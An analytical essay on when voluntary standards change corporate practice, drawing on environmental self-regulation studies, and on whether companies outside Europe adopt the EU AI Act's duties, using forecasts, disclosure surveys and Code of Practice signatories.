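Neither gap has to be deliberate. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen's *Faking It or Muddling Through* (2012) draws on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinationals. It finds that companies under identical pressure separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. When local managers responded without coordination across the company, some separated the two on purpose, while in other cases the gap was unplanned. Penalties may deter deliberate separation, but unplanned gaps probably call for clearer instructions more than punishment.

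### Two environmental programmes

Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, tested whether ISO 14001 helps factories obey the law. They thought a management system might help factories that break rules out of ignorance, by making them look for the causes of violations. Regular visits from an outside auditor would also make it riskier to break rules knowingly.

The study covered 3,709 American facilities subject to air pollution law, of which 151 had a certificate by the end of 2001. Potoski and Prakash counted the months in 2000 and 2001 when regulators listed each facility as out of compliance. They adjusted for earlier violations, inspections, size, industry and the factors that led facilities to seek certification. They estimated that a certificate reduced the time out of compliance by about 7 percentage points, or 25 days a year.

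The size of this effect depends heavily on the adjustments. The paper also gives averages of 11.4% of the time for certified facilities and 12.5% for the others, a difference of only about four days a year. The direction of the effect is more reliable, since certified facilities also did better in several other statistical models. Potoski and Prakash do not claim that the standard would work as well where environmental law is weaker.

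The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme began in 1989, after public opinion had turned against the industry. The 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people, had damaged its reputation most. The industry's main American trade association made the programme a condition of membership. Its six codes contained over 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets and graded its own progress, and no outsider had to check the grades. One of the association's board members described the approach as gentle, with no threat of force behind it, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

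King and Lenox describe three ways such a programme might still work. Executives might feel ashamed to report poor progress in front of their peers, companies might come to accept new ideas about what they owed their neighbours, and engineers might teach each other cheaper ways to cut waste. The association held thousands of meetings a year where this could happen.

King and Lenox found no evidence that members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, improved faster on toxic emissions than non-members. They followed 3,606 chemical facilities from 1987 to 1996, using the emissions that American law requires factories to report. They weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous each one is, and compared each facility's emissions with those expected for its size and type of product. In the simpler models, members improved more slowly than non-members. In models that allowed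 for lasting differences between firms, the two groups did not differ significantly.

The whole industry's emissions, weighted for toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period, so a member that merely kept pace could still have presented its record as a success. Only the comparison with non-members suggests that the programme added little or nothing. However, King and Lenox measured only emissions, and members may have made more progress in other areas, such as preventing accidents.

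Potoski and Prakash suspect that ISO 14001 worked better because of its outside audits. In interviews, regulators and plant managers repeatedly told them that audits discouraged companies from neglecting the standard. The two studies cannot prove this, because they cover different industries and years, and one counted legal violations while the other measured emissions. The difference in measures may not matter much, since Prakash and Potoski's later book, *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, reports that ISO 14001 members also pollute less on average.

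Sanctions may also be part of the explanation. American nuclear power companies run their own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees, who considers it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. The institute has twice shown its assessments to the government's nuclear regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The chemical association had no comparable regulator to call on, and competition law limited the penalties it could impose on its members. But the nuclear industry also had fewer companies and less competition between them, which makes cooperation easier with or without sanctions.

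### Which firms join

If certified factories break fewer rules, it may be because well-run factories are the ones that seek certificates. This selection problem affects almost every study of voluntary programmes.

In both these programmes, however, some weaker performers were more likely to join than the best ones. Potoski and Prakash found that facilities with middling compliance records were more likely to get an ISO 14001 certificate than those that always complied or never did. Frequent government inspections also made a facility more likely to seek one. Responsible Care attracted large and well-known companies, but also companies that polluted more than others of their size and type.

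King and Lenox think dirtier companies had more to gain from the programme's good reputation. Membership made companies look alike to outsiders, and after an accident a company could cite its membership as evidence that it had been careful. Economists call this attraction of poor performers adverse selection. In *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, Lenox (2004) discusses it as one of three main challenges to self-regulation, along with moral hazard, when members neglect their duties because nobody is checking, and free riding, when companies benefit from the industry's better reputation without contributing to it.

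Selection can therefore make a programme look either better or worse than it is. Researchers can adjust for differences they can measure, such as past violations, but not for those they can't, such as a new plant manager who gets the factory certified but would have cleaned it up anyway. Random assignment solves this problem because chance alone decides which factories enter the programme.

### The Gujarat audit experiment

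In the Indian state of Gujarat, the most polluting factories must have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year. Each factory traditionally chose and paid its own auditor, as firms do for ISO certificates. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years to test a different arrangement (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

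The experiment included all 473 eligible plants, mostly textile factories, in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly selected 233 plants for the new arrangement and left the other 240 under the old one. The new arrangement had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the cost of proper measurements.
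3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, some auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but the researchers estimated that proper measurements at a textile plant cost about 40,000.

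To find out how inaccurate these reports were, the researchers also ordered back-checks at some of the plants under the old arrangement. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, while the back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors put 73% of plants just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of the permitted level, compared with 19% in the back-checks. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

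The new arrangement reduced these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time, and they reported more honestly at the plants where the new rules applied. The improvement therefore came from changing the auditors' incentives, not from finding more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new arrangement were also polluting less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mainly because their wastewater was cleaner. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

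The way the regulator punished violations probably explains this pattern. When it found pollution more than ten times the limit, it warned the plant of closure or had the plant's power cut off in over 70% of cases. When pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so in under 10% of cases. A plant slightly over the limit therefore risked little by reporting honestly.

The pollution result is less certain than the reporting result. It depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and it shrinks by a third to a half when the researchers limit the influence of the most extreme readings. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300, but they stress that these figures depend on strong assumptions.

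The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests the payments had their own effect. But the changes also reinforce each other. A fixed fee achieves little if plants can still look for a lenient auditor, and an assigned auditor can still take a bribe if nobody repeats the measurements.

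A voluntary standard could not easily copy this reform. Gujarat's regulator could force plants to accept an auditor and shut them down, while ISO can do neither. The audited firm hired its own auditor in every market Duflo and colleagues knew of. A large customer might come closest to the Gujarat arrangement by choosing and paying the auditor itself and cancelling orders when the results were bad.

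### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Honest measurement may not help if a firm can tell when it is being measured. By 2015 Volkswagen had sold about 11 million diesel cars worldwide with software that could recognise an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the car's pollution controls fully during the test and weakened them on the road. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, some of the cars sold in the US emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road.

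Volkswagen's cars met the emissions limit in the laboratory, and the test equipment was accurate. But they exceeded the limit on the streets, where it was meant to protect people from polluted air. Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the high emissions by fitting portable instruments to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Volkswagen at first blamed technical problems. In September 2015, when American regulators were withholding approval for its next models, it admitted using software to pass the laboratory tests.

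Volkswagen exploited a predictable test to evade a law, and firms can exploit any predictable test of a voluntary norm in the same way. Plants in Gujarat knew when their auditors were coming, so they could have run their filters only on that day. They could not prepare as easily for an unannounced back-check. If an employer always tests Larkfield's hiring software with the same thousand CVs, Larkfield can adjust the software until it ranks those CVs fairly, but the software may still treat real applicants badly.

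### Customers, regulators and staff

Firms with the same certificate can behave quite differently. Christmann and Taylor (2006), in *Firm self-regulation through international certifiable standards*, found that ISO-certified firms in China chose how fully to comply with the standard. Their choice depended on what customers wanted, how closely customers monitored them and what penalties they expected customers to impose. An earlier version of the study, Christmann and Taylor (2005), also lists firms' capabilities as a factor, since some firms may lack the skills to comply fully.

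Every firm in this study had a certificate, so the result cannot come from differences between firms that seek certificates and firms that do not. It could still reflect selection by customers, since demanding ones may choose suppliers that already work carefully. Even so, the study gives buyers reason not to rely on a certificate without visiting the factory.

Regulators can also influence whether firms keep voluntary promises. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities that had committed to look for their own violations and report them. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and also if they had committed without an explicit threat of punishment. A plausible explanation is that a firm that promises reform to escape a penalty has less reason to continue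 once the threat has passed.

Facilities that had often broken the law were significantly less likely to keep their promises. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation cannot replace ordinary enforcement. Their companion study, summarised in strategy+business' *The Benefit of Self-Regulation Policies*, found that self-policing can help firms with good records but probably won't reform firms with a history of violations.

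This seems to conflict with Potoski and Prakash, who estimated that ISO 14001 reduced time out of compliance by 7.7 percentage points among all facilities but by only 6.5 among those with perfect records. That difference is small and may be due to chance. Also, an outside auditor checks ISO 14001 facilities every year, while self-policing facilities mainly check themselves, and a badly run factory may need the auditor more.

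There is much less evidence about staff. A company can give its head of safety the power to stop a product launch, or only the job of writing an annual report, and outsiders may see the same title in both cases. Potoski and Prakash mention that Baxter and Eli Lilly, two healthcare companies, hired extra people for ISO 14001, but partly to handle the paperwork. American firms with European offices gave Americans greater privacy rights, but this is only indirect evidence that such staff matter. None of these studies tested whether staff need the authority to delay or change a product, though it is reasonable to think they do.

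### Six conditions

Six conditions seem to make substantive adoption more likely, though the evidence for some is much better than for others.

| Condition | Main evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can measure the results | Public emissions data allowed King and Lenox to check Responsible Care, and road tests exposed Volkswagen | Measurement revealed these failures but did not prevent them |
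| Auditors do not depend on the firm they audit | False reports fell by about 80% in the experiment by Duflo and colleagues | One legal audit system in one Indian state, with four changes made at once |
| Customers check | Christmann and Taylor found fuller compliance where customers monitored suppliers | Demanding customers may choose careful suppliers |
| The law is a credible threat | Short and Toffel found that closely watched facilities kept more of their promises | Promises made under an explicit threat were less reliable |
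| Members face sanctions for breaking the rules | Responsible Care had none and showed no benefit, while the nuclear industry's programme could involve the regulator | The two industries differ in other ways |
| Responsible staff have authority | Indirect evidence from multinationals | No direct test |

Some of these conditions can come from outside the programme. ISO cannot fine a factory, but ISO 14001 seems to have helped American factories follow rules that the government enforced. In a country with weak enforcement, the same certificate might have less effect.

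The conditions also depend on each other. Honest audits in Gujarat reduced pollution mainly at the plants the regulator was likely to punish. If customers or regulators ignore an accurate report, the firm has little reason to act on it.

Andrew King, one of the two researchers who studied Responsible Care, draws similar conclusions in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*. He thinks that to be effective, a programme needs pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, clear and impartial assessment of its members, and a forum for revising its rules as circumstances change.

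### Can an empty promise bind a firm later?

One defence of symbolic commitments is that even insincere ones are worth having if they often create obligations the firm did not foresee. A company may publish a policy only to quieten its critics, but the people it hires to run the policy may take it seriously. Critics can then compare the company's conduct with its promise, and courts may hold the company to that promise.

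Responsible Care is a good test of what critics can do, because it began without outside checks and independent researchers later showed that it was not working. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports the industry's response that it had replaced the old codes with a modernised management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. King writes that a federal government report credited his and Lenox's research with a direct role in improving Responsible Care. Evidence that the association's members had not done better was embarrassing because the association had publicly promised that they would.

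But these reforms came more than a decade after the programme began, and the critics needed data that companies published only because the law required it. King and Lenox note that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. Stricter rules also do not guarantee cleaner factories. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle that the industry had become cleaner mainly because of public pressure and greater efficiency.

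An empty promise may also reduce the pressure on a firm to improve. After Responsible Care began, non-members cut their emissions faster than before, while members continued at about their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have shifted critics' attention to non-members. If so, joining reduced the pressure on some of the dirtier companies for several years.

There is less evidence that staff gradually turn a firm's promise into practice. In Short and Toffel's study, the facilities with the worst records were the least likely to follow through, even though better behaviour there would have benefited the public most. Staff may have made a difference at some of these facilities, but not enough to change the overall pattern.

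Courts and regulators can punish firms that break their promises. The US government's case against Facebook, for example, relied partly on the company's own statement about facial recognition. Johnston explains in a working paper published by Harvard's Kennedy School that such liability matters because all companies have reasons to hide bad news and exaggerate good news, and a private certifier is not automatically more credible than the company it certifies. How far their claims can be trusted therefore depends largely on whether the law punishes misleading ones.

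A public promise is easiest to enforce when it is specific. Suppose Larkfield says on its website that it tests its software every month and retrains it whenever older applicants are 5% less likely to reach an interview. If this were false, a former employee with the test records could show it. If Larkfield says only that it is committed to fair hiring, a court would find it much harder to decide whether the company had broken its promise. A company advised of this difference may choose the vaguer wording.

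## Do the conditions for EU influence hold for AI?

Some of the AI Act's duties are much easier for firms to confine to Europe than others. Several concern the model itself, which a developer usually builds once for all countries. Others concern what happens when someone uses the model, which software can vary by the user's location. If Bradford's theory of the Brussels Effect is right, firms will tend to follow the duties on a shared model everywhere, but follow many of the duties on its use only in Europe.

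### Which duties can stay in Europe?

The table lists eight of the Act's requirements and what a firm would have to do to avoid applying each one to customers outside the EU. The judgements apply Siegmann and Anderljung's reasoning about early and late forks to the Act as it now stands.

| Duty | What a separate non-EU version would take | Cost of separating |
|---|---|---|
| Training-data choices | A second data set and a second model, or adjustments to a finished model | High for a second model, much lower for adjustments |
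| Pre-release safety tests | A different model for other countries, or keeping the model out of the EU | High: a second model or lost EU sales |
| Technical documentation | Withholding a document that already exists | Almost nothing, but it saves little |
| Incident reporting | Sending reports only to EU authorities | Almost nothing, though separate monitoring would cost more |
| Chatbot disclosures | Showing the notice only to users in the EU | Almost nothing |
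| Content marking | Switching the marks off for users elsewhere | Low, but unmarked content may end up in the EU |
| Human review of decisions | Removing the review step | Low, and it saves on staff |
| Prohibited uses | Blocking the product or function in the EU | Low, since the ban ends EU sales anyway |

Training a second model is the largest of these costs. Siegmann and Anderljung cite an estimate that OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train, at a time when the computing power used for leading models was doubling roughly every six months. A developer is unlikely to pay for training twice just to offer Europeans a model trained on better data.

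The data duty could still force developers to separate their models. The draft Act required providers of high-risk systems to take account of where customers would use them. If regulators read this strictly, Larkfield, the hypothetical Ohio maker of hiring software, might have to train its model for Germany only on European applications. That model could misjudge American CVs, so Larkfield would need another for Ohio, and Americans would gain nothing from the improved European data.

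Testing a shared model protects everyone only if the developer acts on the results everywhere. Suppose a test shows that a model gives useful advice on growing a dangerous virus. If the developer retrains the model to refuse, the change applies in Texas as well as Germany. If it instead adds a filter that screens users' questions, it could turn the filter on only for European users, but it would have little reason to, because a virus released in Texas can spread to Germany. That reason doesn't apply to a safeguard against unfair hiring, because the harm to an applicant in Texas doesn't spread to Germany.

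A company can confine software to one market more easily than it can confine knowledge. Suppose Larkfield's monitoring in Germany reveals that its software marks down people who took time off to raise children. Siegmann and Anderljung say a company in this position may feel compelled to fix the problem everywhere, particularly if an American court would conclude that it should have known about the same fault at home. They add that fear of such a ruling could instead lead companies to separate their products and risk teams, so that a fault found in Europe is weaker evidence of one in the American version.

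Part of the cost of managing risks is fixed. A 2021 study for the European Commission, which Siegmann and Anderljung quote, estimated that a new quality management system costs €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain. Once a firm has such a system for Europe, using it elsewhere should be fairly cheap, unlike employing people to review individual decisions.

Bans rarely spread through firms' product choices, because a company that withdraws a banned product from Europe has no compliant version to sell elsewhere. A ban might still make the product less respectable, but public criticism can do this without a European ban. Microsoft, Amazon and IBM all announced in 2020, a year before the Commission proposed the Act, that they would not sell facial recognition to American police departments.

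### Two forecasts from 2022

While the Act was still a draft, Siegmann and Anderljung tried to predict which parts firms would apply worldwide, as did Alex Engler in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*.

| Part of the Act | Siegmann and Anderljung | Brookings |
|---|---|---|
| AI in regulated products | Likely, where the requirements are new | Likely, though others will help write the rules |
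| Hiring and worker management | Plausible, if buyers see better quality | Likely on international platforms, less so in local software |
| Government uses | Unlikely | An inspiration to other countries at most |
| General-purpose models | Likely for some | No forecast |
| Chatbot disclosures | Likely for some, if customers value them | Likely on most websites, less so in phone apps |
| Prohibited uses | Mostly unlikely | Mostly confined to the EU |

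In both forecasts, EU influence is most likely for regulated products such as medical devices. Much of the cost of developing a device goes into studies that prove it safe and effective, so a manufacturer would not want to repeat them for a second version. Device makers already tend to build one product that satisfies both European and American regulators. Governments, by contrast, often prefer suppliers from their own region, and credit-scoring companies mostly work within one country or region.

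The two analyses disagree less than they seem to, partly because they define "Brussels Effect" differently. Siegmann and Anderljung apply the term to any spread of EU regulation, while Brookings reserves it for rules that the EU sets alone through the pull of its market. Suppose an American company builds all its pacemakers to a European AI standard that the company helped write through an international standards body. Both analyses would count this as European influence, but Brookings would add that the EU had not set the standard alone.

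Brookings disagrees with Siegmann and Anderljung about chatbot notices, though both sources think a notice costs almost nothing to add. Brookings infers that companies will not make a separate chatbot for Europeans and will show the notice on most websites worldwide. Siegmann and Anderljung argue that hiding the notice from non-Europeans would be just as cheap, so companies will show it to Americans only if Americans appreciate it or resent a double standard.

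Websites can switch cookie banners on or off by location, as they can chatbot notices. Some popular websites show the banners to every visitor and others only to Europeans, which suggests that chatbot notices could either spread beyond Europe or stay there. The notices may spread further than the banners, because they don't give people a chance to refuse tracking that earns the website money. But the EU might not be the cause of that spread. A 2018 California law requires large websites to disclose some bots, and a company that labels its chatbot for Californians may find it simplest to label it for all Americans.

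The analyses also differ somewhat over online platforms. Brookings uses the example of LinkedIn, whose software recommends jobs and candidates using data from a single worldwide network. Its models are hard to divide by country, so changes made for Europe would largely apply to everyone. Siegmann and Anderljung agree about changes to the data or the model, but they think a platform could limit other changes to Europe, such as adding human oversight or filtering the results.

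Larkfield is less likely to spread the Act if it trains a new model for each employer. Brookings predicts that such a developer would follow the Act for its European models and adopt only a few cheap features for the rest. For example, it might keep logs everywhere, because the code already exists and the logs are useful, but skip human oversight and expensive data cleaning outside Europe.

Siegmann and Anderljung's forecast for general-purpose models depended on whether the final Act would cover them, which it does. They also expected firms that build high-risk products on these models to demand compliance from developers by contract. Developers can avoid such demands by forbidding high-risk uses, which loses them some sales but gives them less reason to prepare their models for the high-risk duties. In 2022, for example, OpenAI's guidelines barred customers from using GPT-3 to help decide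 who was eligible for credit, employment or housing.

### Would it be good if the Act spread?

A rule can spread widely and still protect people badly. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) summarises Almada and Radu's argument that this could happen with the Act. The Act aims to protect fundamental rights but borrows its method from product safety law, which has a narrower purpose. If the Act became the global standard, they argue, it would export an approach that falls short of that aim and might even help to undermine those rights.

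Product safety law works best when inspectors can define a fault and measure it, such as a battery that overheats. Unfair treatment is often harder to define and measure. Larkfield's software might rank older applicants slightly lower at every employer, by a margin too small for any one employer to call a fault. An older applicant who is screened by the same software in fifty applications may never get an interview. If employers in Ohio take a European declaration of conformity as proof of fairness, they may stop checking for unfair treatment.

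This objection is strongest where the Act's approach replaces a better one, such as an anti-discrimination law that lets applicants sue. If no rules cover hiring software, even an imperfect check before sale would probably help applicants.

Poorer countries may find it harder to choose better rules. Brookings expects Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn, to oppose laws elsewhere that conflict with the AI Act, because LinkedIn could not easily follow both. A government with a small market and few technical specialists would find it hard to resist such a company. The cost of compliance could also become a trade barrier for the country's software firms, as happened with ISO 9000. A developer in Nairobi, for example, could face this barrier if its large customers began to expect European conformity documents.

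### The market and the competition

The EU market has to be worth the cost of compliance, or firms will leave and have no EU-compliant practices to extend elsewhere. Siegmann and Anderljung estimate that the EU makes up at least 15% of the world AI market. They based this on several rough measures: Europe's share of AI spending in 2021 (about 20%) and the EU's shares of the software market (about 22%) and world output (about 15%).

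European AI spending has grown quickly since then. *European AI Spending to Reach $290 Billion by 2029* (La Croce, 2026), a forecast by the market research firm IDC, predicts growth of 33.7% a year from 2025. This implies spending of about $91 billion in 2025, roughly twice what IDC's 2021 forecast implied for that year, although IDC may have changed what it counts as AI. The 2026 forecast covers all of Europe and gives no world total, so Europe's share could have fallen even as its spending rose. Still, the growth suggests that leaving Europe would cost AI companies more now than it would have in 2021.

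The market for high-risk systems is much smaller. The Commission estimated that they would make up 5% to 15% of AI systems in the EU. If they accounted for the same share of spending and the EU had a fifth of the world market, the Act's most detailed duties would cover products worth 1% to 3% of world AI spending. Each firm's own sales matter more to it than these totals. A device maker that earns a third of its revenue in Europe will adapt, while an American start-up with two German customers might drop those customers.

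European buyers cannot easily avoid the Act either. Manufacturers have slightly more freedom, since they could build their next factory outside the EU if complying with the rules for AI in machinery became too expensive, but Siegmann and Anderljung doubt that many would move an existing one.

Competition outside Europe is a greater obstacle. Siegmann and Anderljung expected a few large multinationals to dominate AI, which would favour a single strict version, but Crum doubts that the market will become as concentrated as the rest of the internet economy. Mok writes in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?* that many governments also want national AI companies and models trained on their own languages and cultures. A developer that applies a costly EU duty in Brazil or India may therefore lose customers to a local rival that doesn't.

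Firms in a crowded market can also benefit from complying. Crum argues that AI companies cannot create enough trust in their products by themselves and so can benefit from regulation. A hospital choosing among twenty unfamiliar suppliers might prefer the one that has passed a European assessment. But compliance attracts buyers only if it covers qualities they care about. An employer may pay more for software that finds better staff, but not necessarily for software that treats rejected applicants more fairly.

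### Pressure from Washington

A strict EU rule adds more when other governments require less. By that measure, the EU's position strengthened in January 2025, when President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety, which had, among other things, required companies to report safety test results. That July, the US government published a plan to remove regulatory barriers to AI. Mok nevertheless thinks the Brussels Effect is weaker for AI than it was for online services. The effect relies on companies quietly following the largest strict market, but the United States and China now treat AI as a contest between nations and support their own industries.

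The US government also objects to EU rules directly. Crum reports that opposition to the EU's digital laws and their penalties features prominently in US government statements. In 2025, this pressure and complaints from European companies and politicians led the Commission to consider pausing the Act. The official reason for the postponement that followed in 2026 was that standards and supervisors were late, and many of the Act's critics were European, so the postponement shouldn't be attributed to US pressure alone.

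American pressure can lead managers to think that the EU will hesitate to fine an American company, which gives them less reason to comply fully even in Europe. It may also make firms that do comply reluctant to be seen imposing a foreign rule on Americans. This reluctance applies mainly to visible measures. A politician can easily attack a label that appears on American screens because of an EU law, but is unlikely to notice that a developer chose its training data with that law in mind.

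The US government also has its own arrangements for testing models before release. These could help safety testing to spread, because a developer that prepares tests for American officials can reuse much of the work for the EU's AI Office. They also make the EU's influence harder to identify, because a developer that tests whether a model can help with hacking or biological weapons may be responding to the US government, to the EU or to its own policy.

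The overlap probably does not cover the whole Act. Siegmann and Anderljung observed in 2022 that American debates about AI regulation focused more on national security than European ones did, and less on product safety and fundamental rights. If that is still true, American testing gives Larkfield no reason to check its rankings for age bias.

### What the postponement changed

The 2026 amendment delayed the duties that the two forecasts discussed most, including those for AI in regulated products, where both predicted the strongest effect.

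A delay can change what a firm builds even if the eventual rule is the same. Suppose that in early 2026 Larkfield was planning to launch a new version of its software that autumn, after the original deadline. Building in the features the Act requires would cost €4 million, but the technical standards were unfinished. If Larkfield built the features at once, there was an even chance that the final standards would require another €2 million of work, bringing the average cost to €5 million. If it waited for the standards, it would spend only €4 million, but it would have to postpone its German launch and lose €3 million in sales. It would therefore build at once.

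After the postponement, Larkfield can launch the new version in Germany without the extra features. It no longer loses sales by delaying them, so it puts them off. The exemption for older systems may let it keep selling the same design after December 2027. Its American customers, who might have received the features because making one version was cheaper than making two, don't get them either.

The wait may also make it cheaper for Larkfield to maintain two versions later. By the time the duties apply, it will have a working product without the European features, and it can add them for Germany and leave the American version unchanged. This matters less if Larkfield rebuilds its product often. Siegmann and Anderljung think firms are more likely to choose a single version in industries that replace products frequently. If Larkfield redesigns its software in 2027 anyway, it will have another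 chance to build the features into one version for all its customers.

Managers who have seen one deadline postponed may suspect that the next will be too, or that legislators will weaken the duties before they apply. A firm that spent early to meet the original date has learned that its slower competitors saved money by waiting.

### A strict rule or a workable one?

Even people who want the Act to spread have a reason to support the delay. Bradford's theory requires a rule to be strict, but firms also have to be able to follow it. Siegmann and Anderljung argue that a well-written rule spreads more easily because it costs less to meet, is more likely to improve customers' opinion of the product and is less likely to conflict with other countries' laws. The draft Act's requirement that training data be "free of errors and complete" was poorly written in this sense, because it is close to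 impossible to meet. During the negotiations, the French government proposed adding "to the best extent possible".

Unclear rules also raise the cost of compliance. The Commission estimated that the draft would add at most 6% to 10% to the cost of developing a high-risk system, while a study it had commissioned put the figure as high as 17%. A finished standard could lower the real cost by specifying which tests are enough. Crum considers the Act too procedural and open-ended to serve as a ready-made global standard. He expects governments to try different approaches and copy what works from each other, a process political scientists call experimentalist governance. On that view, a delay that produces usable standards could do more for the Act's influence abroad than an early deadline that firms struggle to meet.

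This argument holds only if the rule becomes cheaper to follow without protecting people less. A standard that describes a reliable one-week test for age bias would save Larkfield months of guesswork while protecting applicants at least as well. Exempting the version Larkfield already sells also saves money, but only because nobody has to run the test.

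## Are companies applying the EU AI Act where they do not have to?

By 2026, researchers could compare such forecasts with what companies had published about their own AI. The broadest evidence comes from the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), which covers 2,972 mostly large companies in eleven sectors. The study used a language model to fill in a questionnaire from each company's annual reports, policies and web pages, recording only answers that a document gave explicitly. Analysts checked at least 10% of the sample, and companies could correct or add to their entries.

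The Foundation published a follow-up analysis of 2,973 companies. It found that 47% of the companies citing the AI Act have their headquarters outside the EU, according to Hajdari's Euronews article, *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*. The Foundation calls this evidence of a Brussels Effect, though one that is "not yet broad-based".

### About 96 companies

The 47% is a share of a small group:

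| Group | Share | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| All companies in the data | | 2,973 |
| Say they follow a framework for governing AI | 13% | about 386 |
| Cite the AI Act as such a framework | 53% of those | about 205 |
| Have their headquarters outside the EU | 47% of those | about 96 |

So about 3% of the sample consists of companies from outside the EU that cite the Act. (One page of the original report gives 28.7% instead of 13% for the second row, but the report's figures for each sector fit only the lower number.)

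Companies based in the EU are much more likely to cite the Act. The original report counts 676 companies in Europe, not including Britain. Even if all of these were in the EU, about 16% of EU companies would cite the Act, compared with about 4% elsewhere. Since some of the 676 are Swiss or Norwegian, the real gap is wider.

About 96 companies outside the EU cite the Act, and about 34 of them are American. Hajdari reports that one in five American IT companies in the sample cites the Act, the highest rate of any American sector. Another 27 of the 96, or about 28%, are Asian, but they are only about 2% of the 1,279 Asian companies in the sample.

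### What a citation can't show

Hajdari's 47% figure is based on where companies have their headquarters, so it does not support the article's opening claim that nearly half the companies citing the Act have no legal obligation to follow it. The article later explains that the Act covers any organisation whose AI systems people use in the EU, and that many of the American companies have a large European business. The number of companies with no duty under the Act is therefore below 96, possibly far below.

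Suppose Larkfield, the invented Ohio maker of hiring software, states on its website that it is "aligned with the EU AI Act". It may be preparing the German version of its software for December 2027. It may already give applicants in Texas the same protections as applicants in Germany, which would be voluntary adoption. Or the statement may be only marketing. All three cases would look the same in the Foundation's data.

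The phrase is even harder to interpret because the Foundation's figures describe 2025, when the Act's detailed duties for high-risk systems were not yet binding. A bank that claimed to adhere to the Act that year could have been obeying the bans and training its staff, but for most of its AI it was describing what it planned to do.

Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO also looked at voluntary alternatives to the Act. Among companies that follow any framework, 12% cite the risk framework of NIST, the American standards agency, and 10% cite ISO/IEC standards. The report concludes that companies are much more likely to adhere to a framework that has the force of law. That is plausible, but it implies that many companies cite the Act because they expect to have to obey it, which counts against treating their citations as voluntary adoption.

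Companies report plans for AI more often than they report specific practices. Across the whole sample, 43.7% report an AI strategy and 40% report a board or committee that oversees AI. Only 12.4% report a policy to ensure that a person oversees AI systems, 7% report assessing effects on human rights, and 2.7% report keeping a formal register of their AI models. The data cover only what companies disclosed, so some may do these things without reporting them. But human oversight is central to the Act's high-risk rules, and a company that had put it in place would have little reason to hide it.

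The companies that cite the Act do better than average on the basics. Hajdari reports that those outside the EU outperform EU companies on having a clear AI plan, board oversight and openness about data. This may be a selection effect, because a company outside the EU that discusses a European law in its annual report probably already has a large compliance department. Even among the companies most engaged with the Act, fewer than one in four assess whether their AI could harm employees' rights.

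Among companies citing the Act, 49.4% of those in the EU offer retraining or courses on AI, compared with 40.6% of those outside the EU. One of the few general duties the Act already imposed in 2025 concerned staff knowledge of AI. The gap is modest and may have other causes, but we would expect it if legal duties change companies' practices more than citing the Act does.

### Who signed the Code

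Developers of general-purpose models can sign the EU's Code of Practice, which is a more definite step than citing the Act. In September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright.

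Meta is the most prominent American developer that refused to sign the Commission's AI Code. It announced its decision before the Commission published the names of the first 26 signatories, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went well beyond the Act.

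The later list is shorter than the first. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a signatory may withdraw at any time, but the list gives only current names, so readers cannot tell from it whether anyone has withdrawn.

Most signatures are weak evidence of voluntary adoption, because the signatories sell in the EU and would owe the same duties without the Code, as Meta, which did not sign, still does. According to TechInformed, most of the big developers signed despite misgivings. Hajdari reports that the Foundation's analysis attributes the American signatures to the companies' wish to keep access to the European market.

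A signature from a developer with no European users would be better evidence of voluntary adoption. Existing signatories could also provide evidence by following the Code for a model they don't offer in the EU, or by monitoring for misuse as closely in Texas as in Germany when less monitoring would save them money. The AI Office reviews the Code at least every two years and will invite signatories to sign each new version. If a future version contains measures that clearly go beyond the Act, signing it will be stronger evidence.

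### Advertising agencies in Belgrade

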